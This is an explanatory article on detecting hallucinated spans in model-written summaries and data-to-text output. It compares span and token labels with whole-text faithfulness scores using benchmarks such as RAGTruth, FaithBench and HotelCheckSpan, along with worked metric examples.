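# Span-level hallucination detection in summaries and data-to-text output, compared with whole-text factuality scoring

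## Conditional generation and the levels at which errors can be marked

Span-level hallucination detection means finding the exact words in a machine-written text that its source material does not support. For example, a language model may summarise a news article mostly correctly but get one date wrong. Most checking methods would give the whole summary a single score or label, while a span detector returns the position of the wrong date.

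The task belongs to conditional generation, which means writing text from a supplied input, called the source. In summarisation, the model shortens a source document. In data-to-text generation, the source is structured data, such as a restaurant's entry in a business directory, and the model turns the fields into sentences. In question answering from given passages, the model has to answer a question using the text supplied with it. A search system often picks the passages, in which case the process is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) contrasts such tasks with open-ended ones like story writing, where a model has to make things up. Anyone with the article can check its summary line by line, which isn't possible for a story because it has no source.

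### Faithful and factual

A statement is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. Neither property implies the other. Maynez and colleagues discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, so the sentence "Zac Goldsmith will run for mayor of London in 2016" is factual but unfaithful as a summary. One model in their study added the year, presumably from its training data.

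Faithfulness to the source and factual accuracy also differ when the source itself is wrong. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, altered facts in small data records and had nine language models put the records into sentences. One record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, although its instructions were to keep every value as given. Writing 2013 would have been faithful but false. Such corrections seem uncommon, since outputs from altered records scored only about 0.05 lower than outputs from true ones when another language model rated them on a five-point faithfulness scale.

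How often unsupported content is true depends on the models and the task. Maynez and colleagues had people assess four older summarisation systems. The best produced faithful summaries 26.9% of the time and unfaithful but factual ones another 7.8%, so nearly two thirds of its summaries were neither faithful nor factual. In *RAGTruth*, a later collection of model outputs, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) separately flagged unsupported spans that may nevertheless be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record has no entry on payment. They flagged 13.5% of all the spans they marked, and about 29% of those in question answering.

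Researchers disagree about whether true statements that are not in the source should count as errors. Maynez and colleagues would accept them in a summary, since human writers also draw on background knowledge. Niu and colleagues count them as hallucinations because, they argue, models often get detailed facts wrong and their stored knowledge goes out of date. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, define faithfulness relative to the supplied or retrieved text and factuality relative to world knowledge at a given time. Counting unsupported statements as errors is more practical for building a detector, because checking faithfulness requires only the source, while checking factuality requires an up-to-date outside reference. Work on conditional generation therefore tends to use faithfulness as its standard, under which a hallucinated span is a continuous stretch of output that the source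 contradicts or does not support.

### From the whole text to the single token

A checker can judge units of very different sizes. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of this choice with one faulty summary. The source is a news report about a man who died in Swansea during a measles outbreak. Tests confirmed that he had measles, but the cause of death was still unknown, and an inquest was due to open and adjourn the following Tuesday. The one-sentence summary gets three details wrong. It describes him as "a man who died of measles", says the inquest is already open, and reports that the post-mortem failed to establish "how he got the illness".

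| Level | What a checker returns for this summary |
|---|---|
| Whole text | One label, "unfaithful", or one number |
| Sentence | One label per sentence, so here again a single label |
| Extracted claim | Five short statements with a verdict on each; only the statement that a post-mortem took place has support |
| Entity | A verdict on each person, place, date or thing mentioned, for example a flag on "measles" |
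| Span | Stretches of the summary itself, for example "how he got the illness" |
| Token | A 0 or 1 for every word: 1 for each of the five words in "how he got the illness", 0 for the supported words |

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write. The extracted claims differ from everything else in the table because they are new sentences, which a model writes from the summary before anyone judges them. A single claim can still mix supported and unsupported information. "The man died of measles" contains a supported part, that he died, and an unsupported cause. Cattan and colleagues therefore use smaller units, question-and-answer pairs that each express one relation between a verb (or a noun for an event) and a participant or circumstance, such as who died or how someone died. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns in their data, some of the pairs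 were supported and others were not. The choice of unit also changes the overall score. In the measles summary, one in five claims is supported, compared with roughly half of the question-and-answer pairs.

Entities are a convenient unit for marking errors when most mistakes are wrong names or dates. The benchmark *HalluEntity* (2025) contains 18,785 labelled entities from ChatGPT-written biographies. Entities suit the measles summary less well, because its premature claim that the inquest "has been opened" goes wrong in the verb phrase, which names no entity.

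Span-level and token-level annotation can mark any wording, but annotators can still miss errors. Cattan and colleagues reproduce an earlier token-level human annotation of the same summary. It marks only the words "how he got the illness" and misses the false cause of death and the false tense.

Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) introduced token labelling to this field as a separate task in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, proposing a binary label for every word of a summary or translation. In their example, a translation has "Jerry" where the source has "Mike", so that word is labelled 1 and the correct words around it are labelled 0. Span marking is closely related, since a run of adjacent 1s amounts to a span. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) apply span marking to data-to-text output, among other things, in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, and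 recommend it for texts where no one can act on a single score.

Error labels can be converted directly only from finer to coarser levels. Huang and Lane's *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a collection of span-labelled test sets, gives a token or sentence the label 1 if it overlaps any marked span, so one wrong word is enough to mark a thirty-word sentence as an error. Belikova and Rykov point out that a whole-text label doesn't identify the words responsible for it, so finding them requires a separate search. A corpus with span labels can therefore be used to test detectors at every coarser level, but one with only whole-text labels can't show whether a span detector marks the right positions.

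### The task in symbols

Let *c* be the source and *y* the output, a string of *T* characters numbered from 0 to *T* − 1. A span detector takes *c* and *y* and returns a set of intervals in *y*:

*S* = { [start₁, end₁), [start₂, end₂), …, [startₙ, endₙ) }

The span includes the character at the start position (square bracket) but not the one at the end position (round bracket), so its length is end minus start. If the source supports everything in the output, *S* is the empty set. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines the task this way. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same source and output but includes the end character in the span, a one-position difference that matters when comparing code.

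The definition doesn't require a reference answer or human-written summary, so a detector can run on output as soon as a model produces it. However, intervals can only cover words that are present, so they can't mark an omission, even when a summary leaves out the most important fact in the article. Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude such omissions from their labels. The intervals in *S* also don't point to any place in the source. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) adds that link as a second output.

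### RAGTruth and the ultrasound example

Most detectors in this line of research train or test on RAGTruth, a corpus by Niu and colleagues. Its 2,965 inputs consist of 989 everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, 943 news articles to summarise, and 1,033 data-to-text inputs. The data-to-text inputs are directory records of restaurants and nightlife venues, with up to three customer reviews attached. Six models from 2023 each wrote one output per input: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Human annotators compared each of the 17,790 outputs with its source and marked 14,289 hallucinated spans in total.

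In RAGTruth, 43.1% of the outputs contain at least one hallucinated span, but the rate varies widely by task and model. It is 68.6% for data-to-text outputs and 29.1% for answers to questions. GPT-4 hallucinated on about 14% of the inputs and Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 66%. The corpus is popular because it is large and its errors arose naturally. Its main limitation is its age, since a good score shows only that a detector works on the mistakes of models that are now three years old, most of them small.

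An example from the question-answering part shows why span detection can be difficult. The first passage retrieved for a question about preparing for an ultrasound says that the best time for a 3D ultrasound is between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy if the aim is good pictures, and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model answered with a list of advice. One item, which begins "For 3D ultrasounds", recommends booking the scan "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotators marked these last eleven words as a conflict with the source. Counting characters from 0 at the start of the item, the hallucinated span is the interval [45, 103), which is 58 characters long.

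Both 20 and 32 occur in the source, so they would pass a check like the simple baseline Zhou and colleagues tried, which flags every output word missing from the source. The sentence is wrong because it links those numbers to the best pictures. In the source, 20 to 32 weeks is the range for good pictures, and 24 to 30 weeks is the range for the best ones. An editor could correct the sentence by changing the numbers to 24 and 30 or by changing "best" to "good". Even in a plain case like this, which words are wrong is a matter of judgement, and the annotators marked the whole phrase.

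### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a detector by comparing *M*, the set of character positions it marked, with *G*, the set that human annotators marked. *M* ∩ *G* is the set of positions in both, and vertical bars stand for the number of positions in a set.

precision = |*M* ∩ *G*| / |*M*|

recall = |*M* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the text marked by the detector that was marked correctly, and recall is the share of the text marked by humans that the detector found. F1, their harmonic mean, is high only when both are high. The same formulas apply whether the unit counted is a token or a whole output. Niu and colleagues report results for both whole outputs and characters.

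Suppose a detector marks only "20 and 32 weeks" in the ultrasound answer. All 15 characters fall inside the 58-character human span, so precision is 1, recall is 15/58 (0.26) and F1 is 0.41. A second detector marks the entire item from "For 3D ultrasounds" onwards, which is 103 characters long. Its recall is 1, its precision is 58/103 (0.56) and its F1 is 0.72. The cruder marking scores much higher, although the first detector picked out the numbers that need checking.

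Plain accuracy, the share of characters labelled correctly, would be a poor substitute because hallucinated text is rare. Yamada and Arase found that it makes up 4.1% of the characters in the question-answering and summarisation outputs of the RAGTruth test set. A detector that never marked anything would label the other 95.9% correctly but have a recall of zero.

The formulas fail on a single output that is entirely faithful, because *G* is empty and recall divides by zero. Su and colleagues, who use F1 as a reward when training a detector, set it to 1 in this case if the detector also marks nothing. For their test results, they avoid the problem by computing F1 once for the whole dataset. Other researchers average F1 over individual outputs, which can give a different figure for the same detector.

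## What a whole-text score computes and what it discards

Most faithfulness checkers score a text in pieces, such as sentences, questions or extracted claims, and then merge the results into one number. The separate results give some information about where an error lies, but merging discards it. The best-known designs date from 2020 to 2024, and researchers still use them as baselines.

### How the main designs reach one number

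One long-standing approach treats checking as a matter of entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another. Zha and colleagues built AlignScore on this idea in 2023, training a model on many datasets to score how well a passage supports a statement. AlignScore cuts the source into chunks *c*₁, …, *c*ₘ and the output into sentences *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ. It scores every sentence against every chunk and keeps each sentence's highest score, since support from one place is enough. Then it averages over the sentences:

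score = (1/*n*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ *a*(*c*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

Here *a* is the trained model's score for one chunk and one sentence. Only the averaging step discards the location of an error. Huang and Lane skip that step and use AlignScore as a sentence-level detector.

In QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis introduced in 2020, one model writes questions whose answers are names or noun phrases in the summary. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. If an inquest is on Tuesday in the source but on Monday in the summary, the two answers to "When is the inquest?" will differ. QAGS measures how many words the two answers share and averages this over all the questions.

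Each question belongs to a known phrase in the summary, so a method like this could mark it. Marfurt and Henderson (2022), in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, tried this with FEQA, a close relative of QAGS, by giving each word the average score of the answer phrases that contain it. In their test set of 150 summary sentences, 14.2% of the words were hallucinated. The word scores reached an area under the precision-recall curve (a measure of precision and recall across all thresholds) of 0.20, compared with about 0.14 for random scores. Limited coverage probably explains part of this weak result. FEQA's questions are about entities, so they may never test a wrong verb.

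SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), scores a text without using its source. The model writes several more outputs from the same prompt, and the method checks whether each sentence of the original output agrees with them. It assumes that invented details change from one sample to the next. Averaging the sentence results gives a score for the whole text. Niu and colleagues tested the method on RAGTruth, drawing three extra outputs per item and having GPT-3.5-turbo check consistency sentence by sentence before merging the results into one verdict. F1 was 74.8 for data-to-text, but only 43.7 for question answering and 40.1 for summarisation. The method also can't detect an error that a model makes every time. For example, some models in RAGTruth often read an empty field in a business record as "no", a mistake that could easily recur in every sample.

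FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into short claims, checks each one against a reference such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the reference supports. A later tool, RAGAs, does the same calculation with the retrieved passages as the reference, so its score measures faithfulness to those passages (Shen, 2026, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Each claim gets its own verdict, but someone still has to match a failed claim to words in the original text. *HalluEntity* did this for its biographies by mapping checked claims back to the entities in the text.

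MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) is a model trained on synthetic examples to decide whether a document supports a single sentence. Its output therefore shows which sentence contains an error. Users need to merge the sentence verdicts only if they want a verdict on a longer text, for instance by rejecting any text with a failed sentence.

The simplest design is to show a language model the source and the output and ask whether the output is faithful. Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On RAGTruth's data-to-text outputs, the model had a precision of 76.6, a recall of 95.5 and an F1 of 85.0. This method produces no scores for individual parts of the output, although the model may explain its answer in words.

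When the same model first split each output into claims, F1 rose to 86.1 for data-to-text and from 54.0 to 60.4 for summaries. Vukovic and colleagues' own method, in which the model loads the source into a database and queries the database about the output's claims, reached 88.4 for data-to-text. Both methods collect evidence on individual claims, but the test used only one label per output.

### Two summaries with the same score

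Suppose a model writes two ten-sentence summaries of medical reports, each with nine supported sentences and one unsupported sentence. The unsupported sentence in one summary calls a waiting room "large" when the report has "small". In the other, it gives a daily dose of 50 mg when the report has 5 mg. If a checker scores each supported sentence 1 and each unsupported sentence 0, both summaries have a mean score of 0.9.

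Instead of averaging sentence scores, a checker can take the minimum, which is the score of the worst sentence. It can also apply an any-error rule, which rejects a text if at least one sentence fails.

| Summary | Mean | Minimum | Rejected by any-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sentences, one wrong adjective | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| Ten sentences, one wrong dose | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| Ten sentences, five of them wrong | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
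| Forty sentences, one wrong dose | 0.975 | 0 | Yes |

None of the rules distinguishes the wrong adjective from the wrong dose. The mean reflects the number of errors, but it also rises when harmless sentences surround a dangerous one, so the forty-sentence summary scores highest. The minimum and the any-error rule avoid this problem, but they treat one error the same as five. They are also sensitive to false alarms, since one mistaken judgement is enough to give a good summary a bad score. A span detector wouldn't necessarily rate how serious an error is either, but it would return the words "50 mg", which a reader could then judge.

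Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, found the dilution problem in HHEM, a small classifier that gives a whole summary one consistency score. It caught only 32.2% of the hallucinated summaries in their test. They argue that most sentences in such a summary are correct and keep the score high. They then split the summaries into segments and rejected any summary with a low-scoring segment. This caught 53% to 54% of the hallucinated summaries, but the share of faithful summaries that passed fell from 79.4% to about 69%. Overall accuracy rose from 55.8% to about 61%. The rejection rule may not account for all of this improvement, because the segmented version also looked up relevant parts of the source for each segment.

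### The effect of length

Under an any-error rule, longer texts fail more often even if the writing is equally accurate. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* claims is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected share of supported claims is 98% at any length. But the chance that a text contains an error is 33% with 20 claims and 55% with 40. A model that gives fuller answers can therefore look much less reliable than a terse one with the same error rate per claim.

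Errors in real texts tend to cluster, which weakens the effect. Marfurt and Henderson adapted an existing set of 250 news summaries and found hallucinations in 0.4% of the words, 3.5% of the sentences and 9.2% of the summaries. The summaries averaged about 3.6 sentences, so if errors had occurred independently in each sentence, about 12% of the summaries would have contained one. Still, Niu and colleagues found that longer outputs in RAGTruth generally contain more hallucinated spans.

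Length can change which of two models looks better. In RAGTruth's data-to-text task, GPT-4 hallucinated in 290 of its 1,033 outputs and GPT-3.5-turbo in 272 of its 1,033. GPT-4 had fewer hallucinated spans in total (354 against 384) but more per hundred words (0.27 against 0.18), which implies that its outputs were shorter. Whole-text labels could have supplied only the number of outputs with hallucinations.

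Counting the outputs that contain an error also stops being informative when nearly all of them do. Llama 2 13B and Mistral-7B-Instruct hallucinated in similar shares of their data-to-text outputs, 95% and 93%, but Llama 2 13B produced 31% more hallucinated spans (2,803 versus 2,140).

### Scoring well without finding the error

Most of RAGTruth's data-to-text outputs contain a hallucination, but Huang and Lane count an average of only 7.2 hallucinated words in test outputs averaging 182 words, or about 4%. A detector can therefore label most outputs correctly without locating any of the errors.

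Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to decide whether an output contained hallucinations and to identify the hallucinated spans. On data-to-text outputs, its F1 was 78.3 for whole outputs (precision 64.3, recall 100) and 28.2 for spans (precision 17.9, recall 66.4).

A useful comparison is a detector that flags every output. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals *r*, the share of outputs that really are hallucinated, so

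F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

GPT-4-turbo flagged every hallucinated output in the test set, and 64.3% of the outputs it flagged were hallucinated, which gives a whole-text F1 of 78.3. The share of test outputs that are hallucinated, *r*, is therefore at most 64.3%, so flagging all 900 outputs would score at most 78.3. It would score exactly that if GPT-4-turbo also flagged all 900, and a little less if GPT-4-turbo correctly cleared some of them (for example, 75.0 if *r* were 60%). In the corpus as a whole, where *r* is 68.6%, flagging everything would score 81.4. GPT-4-turbo's whole-text F1 is thus weak evidence that it could tell hallucinated outputs from faithful ones. The span score is lower but more informative, because marking every word as hallucinated would score only about 8.

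A detector can also score well without checking anything, by exploiting differences between tasks. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested a rule that labels every data-to-text output hallucinated and every other output faithful. They measured it by AUC, the chance that a random hallucinated output receives a higher score than a random faithful one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the rule reached 0.71 on outputs from Llama 2 7B. The two versions of ReDeEP, a detector that uses a language model's internal activity, reached 0.73 and 0.75. The token-based version fell to 0.40, worse than guessing, on the data-to-text outputs alone.

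A detector can have a high F1 even when it cannot tell hallucinated outputs from faithful ones. Dubanowska and colleagues trained one detector on question answering and applied it to data-to-text, where it flagged every output. Since 82% of those outputs were hallucinated, its precision was 0.82 and its recall was 1, which gives an F1 of 0.90 by the usual formula. Its AUC was 0.5, the level expected from chance.

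Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, found a different shortcut in HaluBench, a test set with whole-text labels. A simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.84 using only the words of the answer. It didn't use the source, so it can't have been checking whether the answer was faithful to it. Volodichev and colleagues filtered the data before running their own tests.

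Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing whether a detector can highlight the incorrect part of an answer. Span labels have their own patterns; for example, hallucinations in RAGTruth's answers and summaries tend to come near the end. But knowing the task or the general style of an answer helps much less in finding the exact words.

### One detector, two scores

Results from Dong and colleagues let us compare whole-text and span scores for the same detectors. They trained SOPO, a detector that lists hallucinated phrases, and three baselines built on the same 4-billion-parameter model. One baseline learned from worked examples (supervised training), and the other two used GRPO and CAPO, forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The table gives F1 on RAGTruth.

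| Detector | Data-to-text, whole text | Data-to-text, spans | Summaries, whole text | Summaries, spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 91.7 | 60.5 | 73.6 | 52.3 |
| GRPO baseline | 91.7 | 64.0 | 69.5 | 53.2 |
| CAPO baseline | 91.8 | 63.7 | 70.5 | 53.2 |
| SOPO | 92.0 | 66.0 | 71.9 | 55.7 |

For data-to-text, SOPO scores 92.0 on whole texts and 66.0 on spans. The 26-point difference doesn't directly measure lost information, because the two tasks aren't equally hard. Hallucinations are common across outputs but make up a small share of the characters, and a span detector also loses points when it finds an error but marks different boundaries than the annotators did.

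On whole data-to-text outputs, all four detectors score within 0.3 points of each other, but their span scores differ by up to 5.5 points. When Dong and colleagues ran SOPO ten times on the full test set, its F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.2 at both levels, so a 0.3-point difference could easily be noise.

For summaries, the supervised baseline has the best whole-text score and the worst span score, so anyone who chose a detector by its whole-text F1 would pick the one that is worst at locating errors.

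### When one label is enough

Some decisions don't depend on where an error is. A publisher that sends every faulty summary back to a human writer needs only a reliable yes or no, and Huang and Lane accept that whole-text detection is useful for such screening. Whole-text detection can also be much faster. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, HHEM finished in 10 minutes, while KnowHalu, which uses several stages of retrieval and reasoning, took about 11 hours. The two were about equally accurate on short answers to questions. Dilution matters less there, because a short answer has few correct sentences to mask a wrong one.

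Whole-text labels also suit comparisons between models whose outputs are of similar length, since these comparisons average over hundreds of outputs and don't need the position of each error. The labels are quicker to collect too, because an annotator can stop at the first clear error and doesn't have to decide where it begins and ends. Annotators also agree on them more often. In RAGTruth, two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole outputs and 78.8% on spans.

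Some detectors use only whole-text information. Shen's method represents an answer and its sources as a graph and computes a few numbers from the whole graph. To test it on RAGTruth, Shen labelled an answer hallucinated if it contained any marked span, and acknowledged that this discards the type and severity of the errors.

A whole-text label of "hallucinated" doesn't show which spans are wrong, because many different sets of spans produce it. Even if annotators mark only whole sentences, a ten-sentence summary has 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong sentences. All but one contain an error and so receive this label. A mean sentence score of 0.9 narrows the possibilities to ten, but doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

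A user with a working checker can sometimes search for the error by deleting one sentence at a time and seeing when the score recovers. This takes one extra run of the checker per sentence, and it fails if something other than the error, such as the format of the source, lowered the score.

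## What counts as an unsupported span and where it begins and ends

Suppose a news report says that a train was 2 hours and 45 minutes late, and a summary says it was almost 3 hours late. Some annotators would accept the rounding, and others would mark it as an error. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair to illustrate this kind of disagreement.

Whoever writes the guidelines for annotators has to decide in advance how much paraphrase and inference to allow, whether a true detail from outside the source is an error, what an empty field in a record means, and how many of the words around an error belong to the span. Corpora differ on all of these decisions, so a phrase can be a hallucination in one corpus and acceptable in another.

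Guidelines matter even when the annotator is a language model. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from their annotation prompt, Llama 3.3 marked 3.4 spans per output instead of 2.4, and its F1 against human annotations fell from 0.16 to 0.09. DeepSeek-R1 marked 1.6 spans instead of 1.0, and its F1 fell from 0.23 to 0.19.

### RAGTruth's four types

Niu and colleagues divide hallucinations into conflicts, which contradict the source, and baseless information, which the source neither states nor implies. They also label each hallucination evident or subtle. An evident conflict, such as a wrong number or a misspelt name, is easy to verify, while a subtle one replaces a term with another that differs in implication or severity. Evident baseless information is invented detail, and the subtle kind adds an inference, an opinion or an assumption about what is normal.

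| Type | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of 500 injured people travelled to Kathmandu by road | A team "airlifted" them |
| Subtle conflict | A review says the restaurant itself is always crowded | The restaurant is "in a crowded area" |
| Evident baseless information | A record lists takeout and doesn't mention delivery | Customers can enjoy "takeout and delivery options" |
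| Subtle baseless information | A recipe says to stir in onions | Stir in "cooked onions" |

Baseless information is much more common than conflict in RAGTruth, especially in answers to questions. An annotator can justify a conflict by pointing to the source line that contradicts the output, but baseless information has no such line, so the annotator must search the whole source. The detector in *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise returns source sentences for a contradicted claim and no evidence for a baseless one.

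The line between evident and subtle is less clear. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, a reviewer praises a restaurant's happy hour, and the output says the happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. They classify this as subtle baseless information, although invented times seem to fit their definition of evident baseless information better. The distinction still has some practical value, since their detector found evident errors more easily than subtle ones.

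RAGTruth counts details that may be true but aren't in the source as hallucinations, and annotators give them an extra tag, *implicit_true*. The tag is separate from the four hallucination types, so anyone who accepts outside knowledge can remove the tagged spans without reannotating the corpus. This would remove about a tenth of the spans in data-to-text, a much smaller share than in question answering. Some of the removed spans could be false, because the tag means only that a detail may be true.

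### Labels for disputed, harmless and misleading wording

FaithBench contains 750 summaries, written by ten language models from the same 75 passages. Bao and colleagues chose passages for which popular automatic detectors disagreed about most of the summaries, so the collection consists mainly of hard cases. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans with one of three labels:

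- **Questionable** means that people may disagree about whether the span is a hallucination at all, as with the late train.
- **Benign** means that the span is clearly a hallucination but that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept it. For example, a passage gives the price of Tesla's Model S, and the summary says that Tesla makes the car.
- **Unwanted** covers every other clear hallucination. If a passage says people believed the Earth was flat, a summary that says it was flat is unwanted.

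These labels let a user choose how strict to be. The table shows the share of each model's summaries that count as hallucinated at three levels of strictness, with the model's rank among the ten in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1, tied) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1, tied) | 61.3% (1) |
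| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3, tied) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6) | 64.0% (5) | 69.3% (4) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from third to seventh because benign additions were the worst problem in 21.3% of its summaries. It would rank above Gemini 1.5 Flash for users who welcome helpful background but below it for users who want nothing beyond the source. Each model wrote only 75 summaries, so small gaps mean little. The four-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo in the first column is a difference of three summaries.

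One weakness of the scheme is that its labels mix two kinds of judgement. Annotators use "questionable" when they doubt whether there is an error, and "benign" when they are sure there is an error but think it doesn't matter. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) criticises both definitions as vague and proposes two replacements. "Out-Dependent" covers statements that a checker can verify only with outside knowledge, and "Ambiguous" covers statements whose verdict depends on interpretation. These labels record why a case is difficult, so users can decide how to handle each kind.

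*HotelCheckSpan* (Schmidtova, Dusek and Mahamood, 2026) labels spans in summaries of hotel descriptions as incorrect, misleading or not checkable. Incorrect text contradicts the description, misleading text takes something out of context, and text that is not checkable gives information missing from the description. The same researchers defined these labels in *Real-World Summarization* (2025).

To compare the schemes, imagine a hotel description that says the beach is five minutes away on foot and that the hotel is quiet in winter. It doesn't mention parking. Under the published definitions, three errors in a summary would probably receive these labels:

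| Phrase in the summary | RAGTruth | FaithBench | HotelCheckSpan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ten minutes from the beach" | Evident conflict | Unwanted | Incorrect |
| "a quiet hotel" | Subtle conflict | Questionable or unwanted | Misleading |
| "free parking" | Evident baseless information | Unwanted, or benign if true and acceptable to readers | Not checkable |

The hotel labels are the most useful for deciding how to repair a text. An editor can use the description to correct the walking time and restore the missing "in winter", but has to ask the hotel about parking or delete the phrase. FaithBench's labels are better for deciding whether a summary needs repair. However, its annotators need to know whether the hotel has free parking, so the test of faithfulness again depends on facts about the world.

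The labels could also help a company decide which errors to fix first. Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed 60 spans that crowd workers had marked in short hotel summaries. They judged that 32 contained no error, 13 would have a low business impact, 13 a medium impact and 2 a high impact, meaning that a client might demand compensation or the company's reputation might suffer. Incorrect statements most often had a higher impact, followed by uncheckable statements. Workers marked incorrect statements least often, in 7% of the summaries, compared with 20% for uncheckable text and 19% for misleading text.

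A text's purpose also affects what counts as an error. Schmidtová and colleagues allow promotional phrases such as "a local gem" in hotel summaries even when the description doesn't support them, because the summaries are meant to attract guests. RAGTruth prompts models for an objective overview of a business and counts unsupported sentiments as subtle baseless information. An annotator could therefore mark the same compliment as an error in a RAGTruth output but not in a hotel summary.

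### Data-to-text and the empty field

With structured data, an annotator can't simply compare one piece of prose with another. The source may contain only field names, numbers and values such as "true", and the annotator has to work out which sentences they support. Consider this invented restaurant record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Takeout | true |
| Outdoor seating | false |
| WiFi | null |
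| Friday hours | 11:00–22:00 |
| Saturday hours | 11:00–23:00 |
| Dining room seats | 40 |
| Bar seats | 12 |

A sentence about this restaurant may copy a value from the record or require some reasoning about the record, and these two operations can produce different kinds of errors.

| Operation | Faithful sentence | Unfaithful sentence | Likely span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a field | It opens at 11:00 on Friday. | It opens at 10:00 on Friday. | "10:00" |
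| Put a field into words | You can order food to take away. | You can order food for takeaway or delivery. | "or delivery" |
| Compare fields | It closes later on Saturday than on Friday. | It closes earlier on Saturday than on Friday. | "earlier", or the whole comparison |
| Compute a total | It has 52 seats. | It has 62 seats. | "62" |
| Infer from a blank | The listing gives no information about WiFi. | It has no WiFi. | "no WiFi" |

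A search for matching words would work for the copied opening time, but it would wrongly flag the correct total, because 52 appears nowhere in the record. Comparisons also make the span harder to choose, because either changing "earlier" to "later" or swapping the two days would correct the false comparison. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues attribute many of the data-to-text hallucinations to inconsistent handling of the structured data, especially times and business attributes.

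If the WiFi field in a restaurant's record is empty ("null"), the restaurant may have no WiFi, or its owner may never have filled in the field. RAGTruth's annotators treat null as unknown, so they mark "no WiFi" as evident baseless information rather than a conflict, because an empty field contains nothing to contradict. "Free WiFi" would also be baseless, unless one of the customer reviews supplied with the record mentioned it. If the field's value were "no", then "no WiFi" would be faithful and "free WiFi" would be an evident conflict.

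Niu and colleagues chose this rule because their records usually express a negative with "False" or "No", which suggests that a blank means something else. They also state the rule in the detectors' prompts so that detectors don't have to infer it. They tag the affected spans *due_to_null* so that users whose own data uses a blank to mean "no" can remove them, as with *implicit_true* spans.

The null rule affects 1,642 spans, or 17.7% of all hallucinated spans in RAGTruth's data-to-text outputs. Null fields account for 59% of GPT-4's data-to-text spans but 18% of GPT-3.5-turbo's. Without those spans, GPT-4's rate would fall from 0.27 to about 0.11 spans per hundred words and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.18 to about 0.15, so GPT-4 would look more faithful than GPT-3.5-turbo rather than less.

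Annotators who agree on how to treat blank fields can still disagree about which words to mark. Suppose an output says that a restaurant has "no outdoor seating or WiFi". The record confirms that there is no outdoor seating but doesn't mention WiFi, and the word "no" applies to both. Marking "no" flags part of a supported statement, but marking only "or WiFi" leaves out the word that makes the WiFi claim negative.

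### Language models compared with human annotators

Because human annotation is slow and expensive, researchers have tested whether language models can mark errors instead. Kasner and colleagues asked six models to annotate weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports generated from data. They compared the results with annotations by 50 crowd workers, selected from 230 candidates through a qualification task. The error categories included contradictory, not checkable and misleading, as well as stylistic problems such as repetition.

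Measured by F1, all six models agreed with the human annotators more closely than the human annotators agreed with each other. The average F1 between two people was 0.13 when both the text and the category had to match, and 0.21 when the category didn't matter. Under gamma, a stricter measure that corrects for chance agreement, only OpenAI's o3-mini exceeded the human level of 0.25. When the category had to match, o3-mini's F1 was 0.38 on football reports, 0.29 on weather forecasts and 0.11 on phone descriptions.

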